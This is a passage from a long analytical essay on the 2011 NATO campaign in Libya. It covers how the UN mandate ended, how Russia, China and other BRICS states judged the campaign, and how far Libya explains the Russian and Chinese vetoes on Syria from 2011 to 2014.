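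Some members used the meetings to object. On 4 May, Russia's representative expressed alarm at the growing number of civilian casualties and said that NATO air strikes had caused some of them. On 28 July, South Africa's representative reminded the Council that it had meant to protect civilians, not to change the regime. He warned that taking sides in an internal conflict set a dangerous precedent and could damage the Council's credibility. Neither statement led to a vote, and neither country had a seat on the North Atlantic Council, which directed the campaign.

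The International Criminal Court offered another possible check, but only after the campaign had ended. On 2 November, its prosecutor told the Council that he would examine alleged crimes by NATO and NTC forces as well as by Gaddafi's side, if his budget allowed. The exemption in Resolution 1970 for states outside the Rome Statute protected American pilots from the court.

### How the authorization ended

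The Council first addressed the end of the mandate in Resolution 2009, which it adopted unanimously on 16 September, more than three weeks after the fall of Tripoli. The resolution created a UN mission to help with policing, elections and a new constitution. It also relaxed the arms embargo and released some frozen assets. On the use of force, the Council said only that it would keep the no-fly zone under review and end both the zone and the authorization when circumstances permitted, in consultation with the Libyan authorities. By then the NTC represented Libya at the UN, so the Council was promising to consult one side in an ongoing war.

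Russia and South Africa voted for the resolution but said they were disappointed that the no-fly zone would continue, because the threats that had justified it no longer existed. A Russian veto would have left the authorization of force unchanged and denied the new authorities a UN mission and badly needed money. The promise to end the authorization later may have been the most that Russia could get.

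Fighting continued in Sirte and Bani Walid. In its forecast for October, Security Council Report (2011) suggested that members might want to revisit the no-fly zone if the NTC gained full control of Libyan territory, which would make the end of the mandate depend on an NTC victory.

Gaddafi died on 20 October, and the NTC declared Libya liberated three days later. Its representatives were then inconsistent about when the mandate should end. On 26 October, Libya's delegate told the Council that Libyans saw foreign control of their airspace as infringing their sovereignty, and he suggested ending it on 31 October. But the NTC had asked for the mandate to stand through the end of 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN votes to end NATO mission in Libya* (2011). Charbonneau reported in *U.N. ends mandate for NATO operations in Libya* that the interim government wanted the Council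 to wait while the government decided whether it needed NATO's help to secure its borders.

On 27 October, all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 2016, which ended the authorization to protect civilians and the no-fly zone on 31 October. CTV News' *UN votes to lift no-fly zone over Libya on Oct. 31* quotes Britain's ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, calling the vote "a really important milestone" in Libya's transition. Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed the draft to give the NTC the two extra months it wanted, but with Gaddafi dead and his last strongholds taken, none of them had much reason to keep the mandate.

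## How Russia and China judged the campaign

Russia and China both voted for the resolution that ended the mandate on 31 October 2011. They had criticized the air campaign from its first days, though in different terms. Russia's two leading politicians had also disagreed publicly about whether Russia should have let the Council authorize it.

### Putin and Medvedev

Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's president in 2011, was in charge of foreign policy, but most observers thought his predecessor Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, was more powerful. On 21 March, two days after the bombing began, Putin told workers at a missile factory that the resolution was "defective and flawed", "allows everything" and resembled medieval calls for crusades. The Moscow Times' *Putin Rips Medieval Crusade in Libya* (2011) reports that he called Gaddafi's government undemocratic but denied that this justified military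 intervention. He also compared the campaign to the invasion of Iraq and said it showed that Russia was right to strengthen its armed forces. In the version on his website, which the economist Paul Gregory reproduced, Putin said the resolution "authorizes anyone to take any measures against a sovereign state".

Putin objected to the text of the Council's resolution, which he read as so permissive that the coalition would have found it hard to break. He did not accuse the coalition of breaking it.

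Medvedev answered within hours that talk of crusades was unacceptable because it could lead to a clash of civilizations. He also defended the abstention. In Interfax's *Expressions like "crusades" unacceptable with respect to situation in Libya* (2011), he says the resolution broadly, though not fully, reflected Russia's understanding of events, so he had told the Foreign Ministry not to veto it. He called this a "qualified refusal from vetoing" that took account of consequences that "were quite clear". He said Russia would send no forces, but he did not entirely rule out a ground operation by others. He considered Gaddafi someone nobody should shake hands with.

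Medvedev seems to have sincerely supported the abstention. He dismissed Russia's ambassador to Libya that month, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011), which describes the abstention as potentially a pivotal moment in Russian foreign policy. The Kremlin had at first wanted to vote in favour, according to a report in the newspaper Kommersant relayed by Expat.ru. OSW (2011), a Polish research institute, noted that Medvedev regretted the civilian deaths but did not expressly condemn how the coalition was fighting.

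Putin insisted he was giving only a personal opinion. But a presidential election was a year away and neither he nor Medvedev had said who would run, so both had domestic reasons to sound firm.

### From Lavrov's complaint to Putin's article

Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov soon made a different charge, that the coalition was violating the resolution. On 28 March he said that the Council's sole aim had been to protect civilians, but that nobody denied reports of coalition aircraft striking columns of Gaddafi's troops and supporting the rebels. The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says No UN Mandate for Strikes on Libya* quotes him as saying that the Council had not sanctioned intervention in "what is essentially an internal civil war".

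The first half of this complaint went too far, because a column of tanks approaching Benghazi was the kind of target paragraph 4 allowed states to attack. His point about support for the rebels was much stronger, since coalition strikes had just opened the road towards Sirte.

Lavrov went further in Belgrade on 19 April, four days after Cameron, Obama and Sarkozy had tied the end of operations to Gaddafi's departure. He said Western attempts to topple Gaddafi violated the resolution and blamed them for the opposition's refusal to negotiate a ceasefire. According to The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Lashes Out at NATO* (2011), he thought the opposition in Yemen was refusing talks for the same reason, hoping that foreign aircraft would come to its aid too. The NTC's rejection of the African Union's plan in Benghazi on 11 April is consistent with his argument about Libya, but his claim about Yemen was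 speculation.

Russian diplomats also objected to who was running the war. In an interview carried by MR Online, Lavrov called the Contact Group a self-organized structure with no legitimacy under international law, and insisted that the coalition had to report to the Security Council. Foreign Ministry spokesman Alexander Lukashevich made the same point about NATO in Interfax's *NATO should not appropriate UN Libya mandate*, and was unimpressed by the alliance's argument that all 28 members had approved its rules for using force. He added that Russia had proposed working out "rules of conduct" while the Council was drafting Resolution 1973, and that Western governments had ignored the idea.

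By the summer, Russia's foreign ministry was accusing NATO of causing heavy civilian losses. Deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko told a European security conference that the coalition was going beyond both Libya resolutions and using disproportionate force (Derechos' *Russia says NATO breaches UN resolution on Libya*). Later investigations documented dozens of civilian deaths from NATO strikes. These deaths are serious, but they do not show that NATO used disproportionate force across the whole campaign.

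During the campaign, Russia agreed that Gaddafi had to go. At the end of May, Medvedev met the other leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial states, in the French resort of Deauville. Their declaration, quoted by RFE/RL, said that Gaddafi and his government had "lost all legitimacy" and concluded, "He must go." Medvedev endorsed it and offered to mediate. He said that none of the other leaders thought mediation would be useless, according to Interfax's *Medvedev says Gaddafi must go*.

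NATO's ministers had used the same words about legitimacy in Berlin six weeks earlier. The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Offers to Mediate Gadhafi’s Removal* (2011) suggests that Russia wanted influence in a changing Arab world and may have been thinking of Libya's oil, gas and future contracts. Whatever its motive, Russia could consistently want Gaddafi to leave under a negotiated deal and deny that the Council had authorized anyone to bomb him out of office. But after Deauville, Russian officials could not fairly complain that the West alone had decided a sovereign government should fall.

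Medvedev's envoy, Mikhail Margelov, travelled to Benghazi and then Tripoli in June to mediate, but failed to move either side. That month Medvedev told the Financial Times that others had turned Resolution 1973 into a scrap of paper to cover a senseless military operation, and that he would not accept a similar resolution on Syria. So Medvedev, who had defended the abstention in March, had come round to Lavrov's view by June, well before Putin returned to the presidency. Russia nevertheless recognized the NTC on 1 September.

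Putin gave his own verdict in an article in the newspaper Moskovskiye Novosti on 27 February 2012, a week before he was elected president again. It was one of several campaign articles, in which Carnegie Endowment (2012) found an abiding faith in Russia's destiny as a great power. Putin wrote that Russia had learned from the "bitter experience" of Libya and opposed any resolution that others could interpret as a signal for military interference in Syria (Salon, 2012). He was defending the veto that Russia and China had cast earlier that month. Nobody should try to repeat the "Libyan scenario" in Syria, he wrote, because it would bring no democracy and would undermine the authority of the UN (RIA Novosti's *No "Libyan scenario" for Syria*, 2012). He wanted an end to violence "no matter from where it comes" and a national dialogue without preconditions (TASS's *Libyan scenario development in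 Syria should be averted*).

This follows from what Putin had said at the missile factory. He thought the resolution's wording had allowed the West to intervene, and he concluded that Russia should block any text that might do so again, even one that did not authorize force. If Russia's problem had been that NATO disobeyed the resolution, it could have asked for tighter mandates and better supervision.

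### China's quieter objections

China's leaders did not argue in public. On 20 March the Foreign Ministry said that China regretted the strikes and disagreed with the use of force in international relations. Two days later it called for a ceasefire and opposed any use of force that would cause more civilian casualties. On 30 March President Hu Jintao told Sarkozy in Beijing that if military action harmed innocent civilians and worsened the humanitarian crisis, it would go against the resolution's original purpose. Lavrov had gone further two days earlier, saying outright that the Council had not sanctioned what the coalition was doing.

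In May, Li Baodong took a firmer line at the Security Council, saying that nobody should attempt regime change or take part in a civil war under the guise of protecting civilians. He was clearly referring to NATO, though he did not name it.

China had more at stake in Libya than Russia did. About 36,000 of its citizens were working there when the uprising began, and the government evacuated them by sea, air and land before the Council voted on force. Chinese companies left behind building sites, equipment and contracts that the Commerce Ministry valued at about 18.8 billion dollars. The evacuation made it easier for China to abstain, because the war would no longer endanger its workers. Whoever won would decide whether to honour the contracts, so Beijing also had good reason not to commit itself early.

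From June China dealt openly with both sides. Its ambassador in Qatar met the NTC's chairman, Mustafa Abdul Jalil. Gaddafi's foreign minister then visited Beijing, and Mahmoud Jibril, who led the NTC's executive, followed two weeks later. The Chinese foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, told Jibril that China regarded the NTC as an important partner for dialogue, which was well short of recognition.

This caution caused difficulties after the fall of Tripoli, when a manager at a rebel-held oil company said that Libya might have political problems with Russia, China and Brazil. In early September The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, published documents from Tripoli which suggested that Chinese state arms companies had offered to sell weapons to Gaddafi's government in July, despite the embargo. China's Foreign Ministry admitted that Gaddafi's envoys had met company representatives, but said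 that the Chinese government had not known about the meetings and that the companies had delivered nothing. China recognized the NTC on 12 September, the last permanent member to do so, and said it hoped earlier agreements would stay in force.

Beijing seems to have had no public quarrel over the war or the abstention comparable to the one in Moscow. China, which was not in the G8, never joined the call for Gaddafi to leave, and its officials kept saying that the Libyan people should decide. Russia's main grievance was that Western governments had used a Council resolution as they liked. Chinese officials talked more about sovereignty and non-interference in general, and about what the strikes might do to civilians.

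Russia and China began to describe the campaign in more similar terms once they had to explain their vetoes on Syria. In February 2012 a commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called Libya a bad example and accused NATO of abusing the resolution by giving one side firepower. China later made Libya part of a broader case against the United States. *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a 2023 paper by its Foreign Ministry, lists the Libyan war among those it says Washington provoked or launched. That description is strange, because Britain and France sought the campaign before the United States did, and China allowed it to go ahead.

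### India, Brazil and South Africa

All five members of the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) sat on the Council in 2011. Their leaders met in Sanya, China, on 14 April. They declared that force should be avoided, and they backed the African Union's mediation. They did not accuse anyone of breaching Resolution 1973, perhaps because South Africa had voted for it.

India's government regretted the air strikes as soon as they started. In May its ambassador, Hardeep Singh Puri, told the Council there was considerable unease about how states were interpreting the duty to protect civilians, and asked who was watching the guardians. Brazil called for a ceasefire on 21 March, and in November it proposed rules for supervising such operations.

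South Africa's complaint deserves more weight than the others because its government helped supply the nine votes the resolution needed. President Zuma rejected "the regime change doctrine" on 21 March, four days after his ambassador voted yes. In June he told parliament that states were abusing the resolution for regime change, political assassinations and foreign military occupation. No foreign army occupied Libya, so the last accusation was wrong, but the first two referred to the April article and the strikes on Gaddafi's compound.

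In August South Africa acted on its displeasure by holding up a US request to release 1.5 billion dollars of frozen Libyan money, which was meant partly to help the NTC. The Council's sanctions committee decides by consensus, so a single elected member can hold up a request, but South Africa had no comparable way to hold up the air campaign. It argued that the African Union had not recognized the NTC, and gave way after the United States threatened to put the matter to a vote of the full Council.

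These three governments had less reason than Russia or China to shield Syria or to criticize NATO for political advantage. They objected at the time on much the same grounds, which is good evidence that reasonable members of the Council had understood the mandate more narrowly than the states carrying it out.

### Did the West deceive Russia?

The best-known Western support for the Russian grievance came from Robert Gates, the American defence secretary in 2011. In his memoir, *Duty* (2014), he wrote that the Russians firmly believed the West had deceived them. They had abstained because they thought the mission was humanitarian, but as the list of targets grew, it became obvious that NATO intended to get rid of Gaddafi. Gates had some opportunity to judge their mood, as he was due to meet Medvedev in Moscow on 22 March, the day after the dispute over crusades, according to The Christian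 Science Monitor's *Gates visits Russia as Putin decries UN action on Libya* (2011). He had also argued against intervening, so he had no great wish to defend the outcome. But he was describing what Russians believed, and they could have been sincere but mistaken.

The record of 17 March partly supports the claim. Supporters of the resolution said their sole objective was to protect civilians, and they did not answer Churkin's question about limits. On 28 March Obama was still warning against making regime change a military aim, but eighteen days later he signed the three leaders' article, a shift that must have looked like a trick in Moscow.

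Rice had made plain before the vote that aircraft would attack ground forces, so the bombing itself was no trick. Lavrov nevertheless objected on 28 March to strikes on columns of troops.

It is harder to judge whether the sponsors were deceptive about the campaign's aim. To have been so, they must have intended on 17 March to use the bombing to overthrow Gaddafi, and hidden that intention. They had openly said that he should go, but it is less clear whether they had already decided to bomb until he did. Lord Richards's testimony suggests that the British had not, although influential people were arguing for regime change while Benghazi was still in danger. The evidence fits governments that gave an assurance, changed their minds within a month, and did not go back to the Council. Russia could fairly resent that as a breach of faith, even if the assurance was honest when given.

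Medvedev's statements are strong evidence against the claim that Russia was deceived. Four days after the vote, when cruise missiles were already hitting Libya, he said he had weighed the consequences and found them clear. RIA Novosti's *Medvedev rebuts Putin over Libya* (2011) quotes him as saying, "I do not consider this resolution to be wrong." He may have been thinking only of air strikes near Benghazi, and it would have been hard for him to admit he had been unsure while his prime minister was attacking the resolution as flawed. Still, if he felt misled about the scale of the operation, he had an obvious chance to say so that day, and he told reporters the opposite.

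Putin was plainly not deceived by the text, since he complained that it allowed everything. Lukashevich's story about the "rules of conduct" also weakens the claim of deception, because it shows that Russian diplomats had noticed the missing limits before the vote and asked for them, but the sponsors refused.

Russia could then have vetoed the draft, or threatened to do so until the sponsors added a sentence excluding the use of force to change the government. The sponsors might have refused, and a veto would have been politically damaging with Benghazi under threat. Permanent members often have to accept some political damage when they use a veto, but Medvedev decided that it would be too great.

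Misjudgement best explains Russia's abstention. Medvedev disliked Gaddafi and wanted better relations with Washington. He accepted a vague text, apparently expecting its sponsors to use it for a limited campaign. They used it for a larger one, and he had kept no means of stopping them.

### Fifteen years of a useful grievance

Lavrov was already complaining about the campaign in March 2011, when the protests in Syria were about two weeks old and no draft resolution on Syria existed. Russia later found the grievance very useful, above all over Syria, but that does not make it insincere.

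The story Russian officials told did change. In late 2012, after militants had killed the American ambassador in Benghazi, Putin pointed to Libya's tribal and clan conflicts and asked reporters whether they wanted the same mistake repeated elsewhere (Johnson's Russia List's *Putin Likens Libya Now to Syria in Event of Invasion*). Much of this argument was fair, but it was about results and would have been just as good if NATO had kept strictly to its mandate.

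In Sochi in October 2017, Lavrov said that NATO had "violated and crushed" the resolution. He said that the Council had allowed force only if Gaddafi's warplanes took off, and that they had not. Libya Herald's *Russian FM Sergey Lavrov slams “dishonest” NATO in Libya* (2017) reports the speech from the state news agency, TASS. Lavrov's account covers the no-fly zone but omits the separate authorization in paragraph 4. It also contradicts his own statement in March 2011 that the resolution's sole aim was to protect civilians, and Putin's statement that it allowed everything.

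Russian state media were still criticising the campaign at its fifteenth anniversary. Sputnik, an outlet of the state media group Rossiya Segodnya, published *How NATO Turned International Law Into Tool to Destroy Libya* on 18 March 2026. The article relies on an interview with Marco Marsili, a researcher at a Lisbon institute, who called the campaign "a legal fraud consummated before everyone’s eyes". He said NATO's members had decided on regime change "probably before the jets even took off", but offered no evidence. He also said they had made no serious attempt to hide the change of objective, which is hard to reconcile with his accusation of fraud.

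Marsili also used the article to warn that any country with oil, gas, uranium or control of a strait could become "a humanitarian target overnight", and Sputnik linked it to its coverage of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The article reported that the Council had authorized all necessary measures to protect civilians but omitted Russia's abstention.

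## The Syria vetoes and how far Libya explains them

Russia and China first vetoed a draft resolution on Syria on 4 October 2011, while NATO aircraft were still attacking Gaddafi's last defenders in Sirte. Syrians had been protesting against President Bashar al-Assad since March, and Britain's ambassador told the Council that the government had killed almost 3,000 civilians. By May 2014 Russia and China had vetoed three more drafts on Syria. None of the four drafts would have authorized force or imposed sanctions.

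### October 2011: a warning of sanctions

France, Germany, Portugal and Britain sponsored the October draft. Under it, the Council would have condemned "grave and systematic human rights violations", demanded that the Syrian authorities stop using force against civilians, and called for a Syrian-led political process. After 30 days it would have reviewed the situation and considered its options, "including measures under Article 41", which covers sanctions and other steps short of force. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria’s Crackdown* (2011) records nine votes in favour and two against, with Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstaining. Nine votes is the minimum for adoption, so the draft would have passed without the vetoes.

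The sponsors had already made concessions. Britain and France had wanted immediate sanctions but dropped them during months of negotiation, and Rice called the resulting text "vastly watered down".

Churkin told the Council that members disagreed about the whole political approach, not the wording. He objected to the accusing tone towards Damascus and the threat of sanctions, and warned that the collapse of Assad's government could destabilize the region. He also complained that the sponsors had ignored Russia's proposal to rule out military intervention. He explicitly linked Syria to Libya, saying that nobody could consider Syria apart from the Libyan experience. He was alarmed that people were describing the handling of the Libya resolutions as a model for future NATO operations. By his account, a demand for a ceasefire in Libya had turned into a civil war, and an arms embargo had turned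 into a naval blockade of the west of the country. Libya was already in a civil war, however, when the Council demanded the ceasefire.

China's ambassador, Li Baodong, cited the principle of non-interference and said sanctions might make matters worse. He preferred a rival Russian-Chinese draft that stressed sovereignty and dialogue. According to the United Nations summary, he did not mention Libya.

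South Africa's ambassador, Baso Sangqu, referred to Libya, though not by name. He said that states had abused Council texts and gone far beyond their mandates, and he suspected that the sponsors meant punitive measures against Syria "as a prelude to other actions". He also confirmed that the sponsors had rejected language opposing military intervention. India and Brazil gave other reasons for abstaining. India's ambassador opposed the threat of sanctions and thought the draft should have condemned violence by both sides, while Brazil's wanted more time to find agreement. Both countries had been unhappy about the Libyan campaign, which may have influenced them too, but only South Africa gave it as a reason.

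Rice denied that the draft had anything to do with Libya or with military intervention. She called the suggestion a ruse by governments that would rather sell arms to Assad than stand with the Syrian people.

### February 2012: the Arab League's plan

In January 2012 the Arab League proposed a political transition in which Assad would hand his powers to a deputy, and asked the Security Council for support. Morocco, then the Council's Arab member, submitted a draft resolution with eighteen co-sponsors, including Libya's new government. Under the draft, the Council would have demanded that government forces and armed opposition groups stop all violence, and that the government withdraw its troops from towns and cities, release people it had detained arbitrarily, and allow peaceful demonstrations.

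The sponsors threatened no sanctions this time. They also addressed Russia's October complaint by stating in the preamble that nothing in the resolution authorized measures under Article 42 of the Charter, which covers armed force. In the record of the UN Security Council's *6711th meeting* (2012), French ambassador Gérard Araud calls the draft "crystal clear" on armed intervention. Thirteen members voted for it, including India and South Africa. India's ambassador noted that it contained no military option.

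Churkin called the draft unbalanced. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012), he said it did nothing to end attacks by armed groups, and that influential governments were undermining a settlement by advocating regime change. His complaint about armed groups was at best half right. The Council would have demanded that they stop fighting too, but only the government would have had to pull back its forces.

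He had a better case on regime change. *Russia, China veto Syria draft resolution* (2012), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, described the Arab League's plan as demanding a change of regime. That is fair, since Assad would give up his powers under the plan. Germany's ambassador answered that the draft did not call for regime change and that Syrians would decide their own political future. Still, the League wanted to achieve the change by negotiation, whereas in Libya foreign aircraft had helped bring it about.

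Li said that "undue emphasis" on pressuring the Syrian government would complicate the crisis. He supported Russia's last-minute amendments and said the sponsors should not have forced a vote while the Council was seriously divided. Rice called the Russian proposals "wrecking amendments". Russian officials were due to meet Assad three days later. Responding to the argument that a few more days would have brought agreement, Araud asked how anyone could speak of a few more days when hundreds of Syrians were dying every day.

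In the United Nations summary of their speeches, neither Churkin nor Li mentioned Libya. Putin mentioned it about three weeks later, when he defended the veto in his campaign article.

### July 2012: observers and a deadline

In April 2012 the Council agreed to send up to 300 unarmed observers to Syria to monitor a ceasefire under Kofi Annan's six-point peace plan. Annan, a former UN secretary-general, was then the envoy of the UN and the Arab League. The observers suspended their patrols in mid-June because of the fighting, and their mandate was due to expire on 20 July.

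Britain, France, Germany, Portugal and the United States proposed extending the mission for 45 days. Their draft resolution, under Chapter VII, would have given the Syrian government ten days to pull its troops back from towns and stop using heavy weapons in them, and threatened sanctions if it did not. Eleven members voted in favour on 19 July, and Pakistan and South Africa abstained. The speeches are in the United Nations' summary *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012), which has the same short title as the February summary.

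Churkin said Russia could not accept a text under Chapter VII that opened the way to sanctions and military intervention, and he complained that the sponsors had not ruled out intervention. Britain's ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, called this fear "irrational". He said the Council often acted under Chapter VII and in this case would not have been using the article on armed force. Guatemala's ambassador pointed out that Article 41 explicitly excludes force.

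They were right about the law. But the sponsors had expressly ruled out force in February, and it is not clear why they did not do so again in July. If they had no plans to use force, they would have given up little by ruling it out again.

South Africa's representative objected that the Council would have threatened consequences for the government but not for armed groups that kept fighting. Li made the same point more sharply and accused the sponsors of a "rigid and arrogant approach". Araud said openly that the sponsors had gone ahead with the vote knowing that Russia and China would veto. By then both sides seem to have been acting partly to put their positions on record. The next day the Council unanimously gave the observers a final 30 days, and the mission closed in August.

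### May 2014: the International Criminal Court

By the spring of 2014 the war had killed more than 160,000 people, according to ambassadors who spoke in the Council. France proposed referring the situation to the International Criminal Court so its prosecutor could pursue crimes by any side, and 65 countries sponsored the draft. The United Nations' *Referral of Syria to International Criminal Court Fails* (2014) records that on 22 May thirteen members voted in favour, none abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft.

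Churkin cited Libya again. According to the Security Council's verbatim record, he said that Libya's referral to the Court under Resolution 1970 had not helped resolve the crisis and had "added fuel to the flames of conflict". He also accused the Court of avoiding the question of civilians killed by NATO bombing. The prosecutor had said he would look at allegations against NATO, but no case followed. Churkin then claimed that the French draft was meant to prepare the ground for military intervention in Syria, a claim Araud said was not even worth arguing about.

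According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014), Wang Min, the deputy ambassador, explained to the Council that China was not a member of the Court and always had reservations about the Council referring countries to it. He also thought a referral would damage trust between the Syrian parties while negotiations in Geneva were stalled. But China and Russia had both voted to refer Libya in February 2011.

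The terms were similar too, including the exemption for nationals of states that had not joined the Rome Statute. Argentina voted for the Syrian referral but objected strongly to this exemption, much as Brazil had done over Libya.

After the vote, Araud told reporters that the three earlier drafts had contained only "threats of sanctions" (United Nations, *UN / SYRIA ICC VOTE*, 2014). This overstated the February 2012 draft, which had not threatened sanctions.

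### From demands to force

Supporters of these drafts repeatedly said that the texts did not authorize force. Resolution 1970 on Libya had not authorized force either, but nineteen days later the Council authorized air strikes, after Rice had argued that its existing demands needed enforcing. A Russian diplomat could see the October draft on Syria as the start of the same sequence, in which Syria would miss the 30-day deadline and Western governments would then cite its defiance as a reason to go further.

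The weakness of this argument is that going further would have required another vote. Resolution 1973 passed only because Medvedev decided not to veto it. If Russia had let the October draft through, it could still have vetoed any later draft on sanctions or force.

Russia had some reason to worry even about a resolution that only made demands. A government that has voted for such a resolution finds it harder to oppose enforcement while the killing goes on, and this pressure had worked on Russia in March 2011. Western governments had also gone to war without a second vote to authorize force. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without Council authorization, and several of its members justified this partly by citing Council resolutions whose demands Yugoslavia had not met. Russia had voted for one of those resolutions. The Libyan campaign must have strengthened Russia's fears, but they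 were already more than a decade old.

### What Libya seems to have changed

In June 2011, before any draft on Syria came to a vote, Medvedev said that he would not accept a resolution like the one on Libya. Medvedev was still president in October, when Churkin gave the Council much the same reason for Russia's veto. South Africa's abstention that month is better evidence of Libya's influence, because South Africa, unlike Russia, had no naval base or arms trade in Syria to protect, and it had voted for Resolution 1973 only seven months earlier.

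China's attitude to the Arab League also changed. China had let the Libyan resolution pass partly out of respect for the League's request. On 31 January 2012 the League's secretary-general and the prime minister of Qatar came to the Council to ask for support on Syria, and four days later China vetoed the draft. The votes on referrals to the International Criminal Court offer the closest comparison, since Russia and China voted to refer Libya but vetoed a referral of Syria on similar terms.

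Libya did not necessarily cause these changes. Syria mattered more to Russia than Libya did, and perhaps to China too. By May 2014 both governments had already defended Assad with three vetoes, so voting to let the International Criminal Court investigate his officials would have been a sharp reversal. Still, the changes in China's and South Africa's positions are hard to explain without Libya.

### Russia's stake in Assad

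Russia had a lot to lose in Syria. CP24, a Canadian news channel, noted after the February 2012 veto that Syria had been a key Russian ally since Soviet times. The Syrian army relied mainly on Soviet and Russian equipment, and the Russian navy had a small supply and repair station in the port of Tartus, its only one in the Mediterranean. Rice told the Council that month that at least one of the vetoing governments was still delivering weapons to Assad. In 2014 Araud offered to vote for an arms embargo on Syria and doubted that Churkin would do the same.

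Russia had no comparable tie to Gaddafi, and by May 2011 Medvedev openly wanted him gone. Russia would therefore have had good reasons to protect Assad from sanctions or an endorsement of his departure even if NATO had never bombed Libya.

Russia and China had also vetoed drafts together before the Libyan war. In January 2007 they blocked one that would have called on Myanmar's military government to free political prisoners and stop attacking civilians in ethnic minority areas. In July 2008 they blocked sanctions on Robert Mugabe and his associates after a violent presidential election in Zimbabwe. IDSA's *Reading the Veto on Syria*, a commentary from an Indian defence research institute, describes Myanmar and Zimbabwe as traditional allies of Russia and China.

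The draft on Myanmar is the closer precedent for Syria, because it neither imposed sanctions nor authorized force. Russia and China argued that Myanmar's internal problems did not threaten international peace and were therefore outside the Council's remit. South Africa voted against both drafts, so it too was suspicious of such resolutions before Libya.

Libya explains even less about the later vetoes. By July 2023 Russia had vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria, and China had joined it on ten. The vetoes after 2014 concerned matters such as the bombing of Aleppo, investigations into chemical attacks, and the delivery of aid across Syria's borders. Russian aircraft had been fighting for Assad since September 2015, so Russia was often protecting its own military operation or the ally it had gone to war to save. The dispute over what NATO did in 2011 does not explain vetoes of drafts that would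 have let trucks bring food from Turkey.

Unlike Russia, China had no naval base in Syria and was not one of Assad's main arms suppliers, so its votes need a separate explanation. Its vetoes in 2011 and 2012 changed no outcome, since a Russian veto alone was enough to defeat each draft. China could have abstained, let Russia take the blame, and avoided offending Arab governments with which it did much more business than it did with Syria. It probably vetoed the drafts to support Russia and to state its opposition to outside pressure for a change of government. The memory of Libya fits that explanation well, but China had already taken a similar position on Myanmar in 2007, before the Libya intervention.

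### Motive and justification

Russian officials could sincerely resent the Libyan campaign and also find it a convenient reason for defending an ally. Their speeches can't show which mattered more, because either motive would have produced much the same speech. Comparing Russia's votes on different draft resolutions or different countries gives better evidence.

The February 2012 draft resolution on Syria ruled out force and threatened no sanctions, so it should have attracted more support than the October 2011 draft if fear of another Libya had been the main obstacle. India and South Africa, which had abstained in October, voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed both drafts. The comparison is imperfect because the killing had worsened by February and the Arab League was now asking for a resolution. The February draft also endorsed a plan for Assad's departure, which gave a Russian government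 worried about regime change by any means a new reason to object. Still, the comparison shows that Russia's resistance went beyond a fear of bombing.

On 21 October 2011, seventeen days after the first Syria veto, Russia and China joined a unanimous vote for Resolution 2014 on Yemen. The Council condemned human rights violations by the Yemeni authorities and urged a settlement, proposed by neighbouring states, under which President Ali Abdullah Saleh would give up power. Saleh had said he would accept this plan, whereas Assad rejected anything similar. Even so, Russia and China were evidently willing to support a leader's negotiated exit at the height of their anger about Libya. Russia had much less invested in Saleh than in Assad.

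Russia was also flexible about Chapter VII. After a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened to strike Assad's forces, and Russia helped negotiate a deal under which Syria gave up its chemical weapons. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2118 and said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply. Russia voted for the resolution, which helped spare Assad an American attack, only fourteen months after vetoing the July 2012 draft, in which a similar threat had supposedly opened the way to war.

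This evidence suggests that Russia would probably have opposed strong Council pressure on Assad with or without the Libyan war. It is less certain that Russia would have vetoed the October draft, which was fairly mild. In August 2011 it had accepted a Council statement condemning the violence in Syria, and Araud claimed that the October draft was close to that statement. Without Libya, Russia might have abstained, or negotiated a version without the reference to Article 41. If it had still vetoed the draft, it would have had less support, because Churkin would not have had an argument that South Africa and others took seriously.

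Scholars mostly combine these causes too, but weigh them differently. Roy Allison, in *Russia and Syria* (2013), thinks arms sales and Tartus explain rather little. He puts more weight on Russian leaders' hostility to regime change promoted from outside, which they connected with the security of their own rule, and on their fear that Islamist militancy would spread if the Syrian state collapsed. Derek Averre and Lance Davies, in *Russia, humanitarian intervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2015), also treat the Russian position as a serious view about sovereignty and international order. Justin Morris, in *Libya and Syria* (2013), pays more attention to the damage from the Libyan campaign, which associated the responsibility to protect with regime change.

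Garwood-Gowers asks in the subtitle of his article whether Libya was the exception and Syria the norm. Judging by Myanmar and Zimbabwe, Libya may well have been the exception. The abstentions of March 2011 then need as much explaining as the later vetoes, and part of the explanation is that Gaddafi had hardly any allies left.

Documents from Moscow could clarify how far Libya explains Russia's vetoes. The most useful would be the instructions sent to Churkin before 4 October 2011 and any record of how the Kremlin and the Foreign Ministry discussed Syria that spring. If officials had decided to shield Assad before mid-April, when Western leaders tied the end of the bombing in Libya to Gaddafi's departure, Libya was largely a justification. If they were ready to accept a resolution on Syria and changed their minds over the summer, Libya was a motive. Records of the private bargaining would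 also help, particularly if they showed that Russia refused even when the sponsors offered to rule out both force and any demand for Assad's departure.

### What the vetoes blocked

No government asked the Council to authorize a military intervention in Syria, so the vetoes did not block one. Western governments had little wish to repeat the Libyan operation there. Assad had a larger and more loyal army than Gaddafi, much better air defences, and the support of Iran. In August 2013 Britain's House of Commons voted against joining strikes on his forces, and President Obama asked Congress to approve them, then accepted the Russian deal on chemical weapons instead. Churkin told the Council in 2014 that the French foreign minister had publicly criticized Washington for not bombing Syria. This undermined Churkin's own warnings, since the country most able to intervene had just declined to.

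Russia and China blocked a condemnation with a 30-day review, support for the Arab League's transition plan, a ten-day deadline backed by the threat of sanctions, and an investigation by the International Criminal Court. UN sanctions would have been harder to evade than those that Western and Arab governments imposed on their own. But imposing them would have required another Council vote, which Russia could have vetoed.

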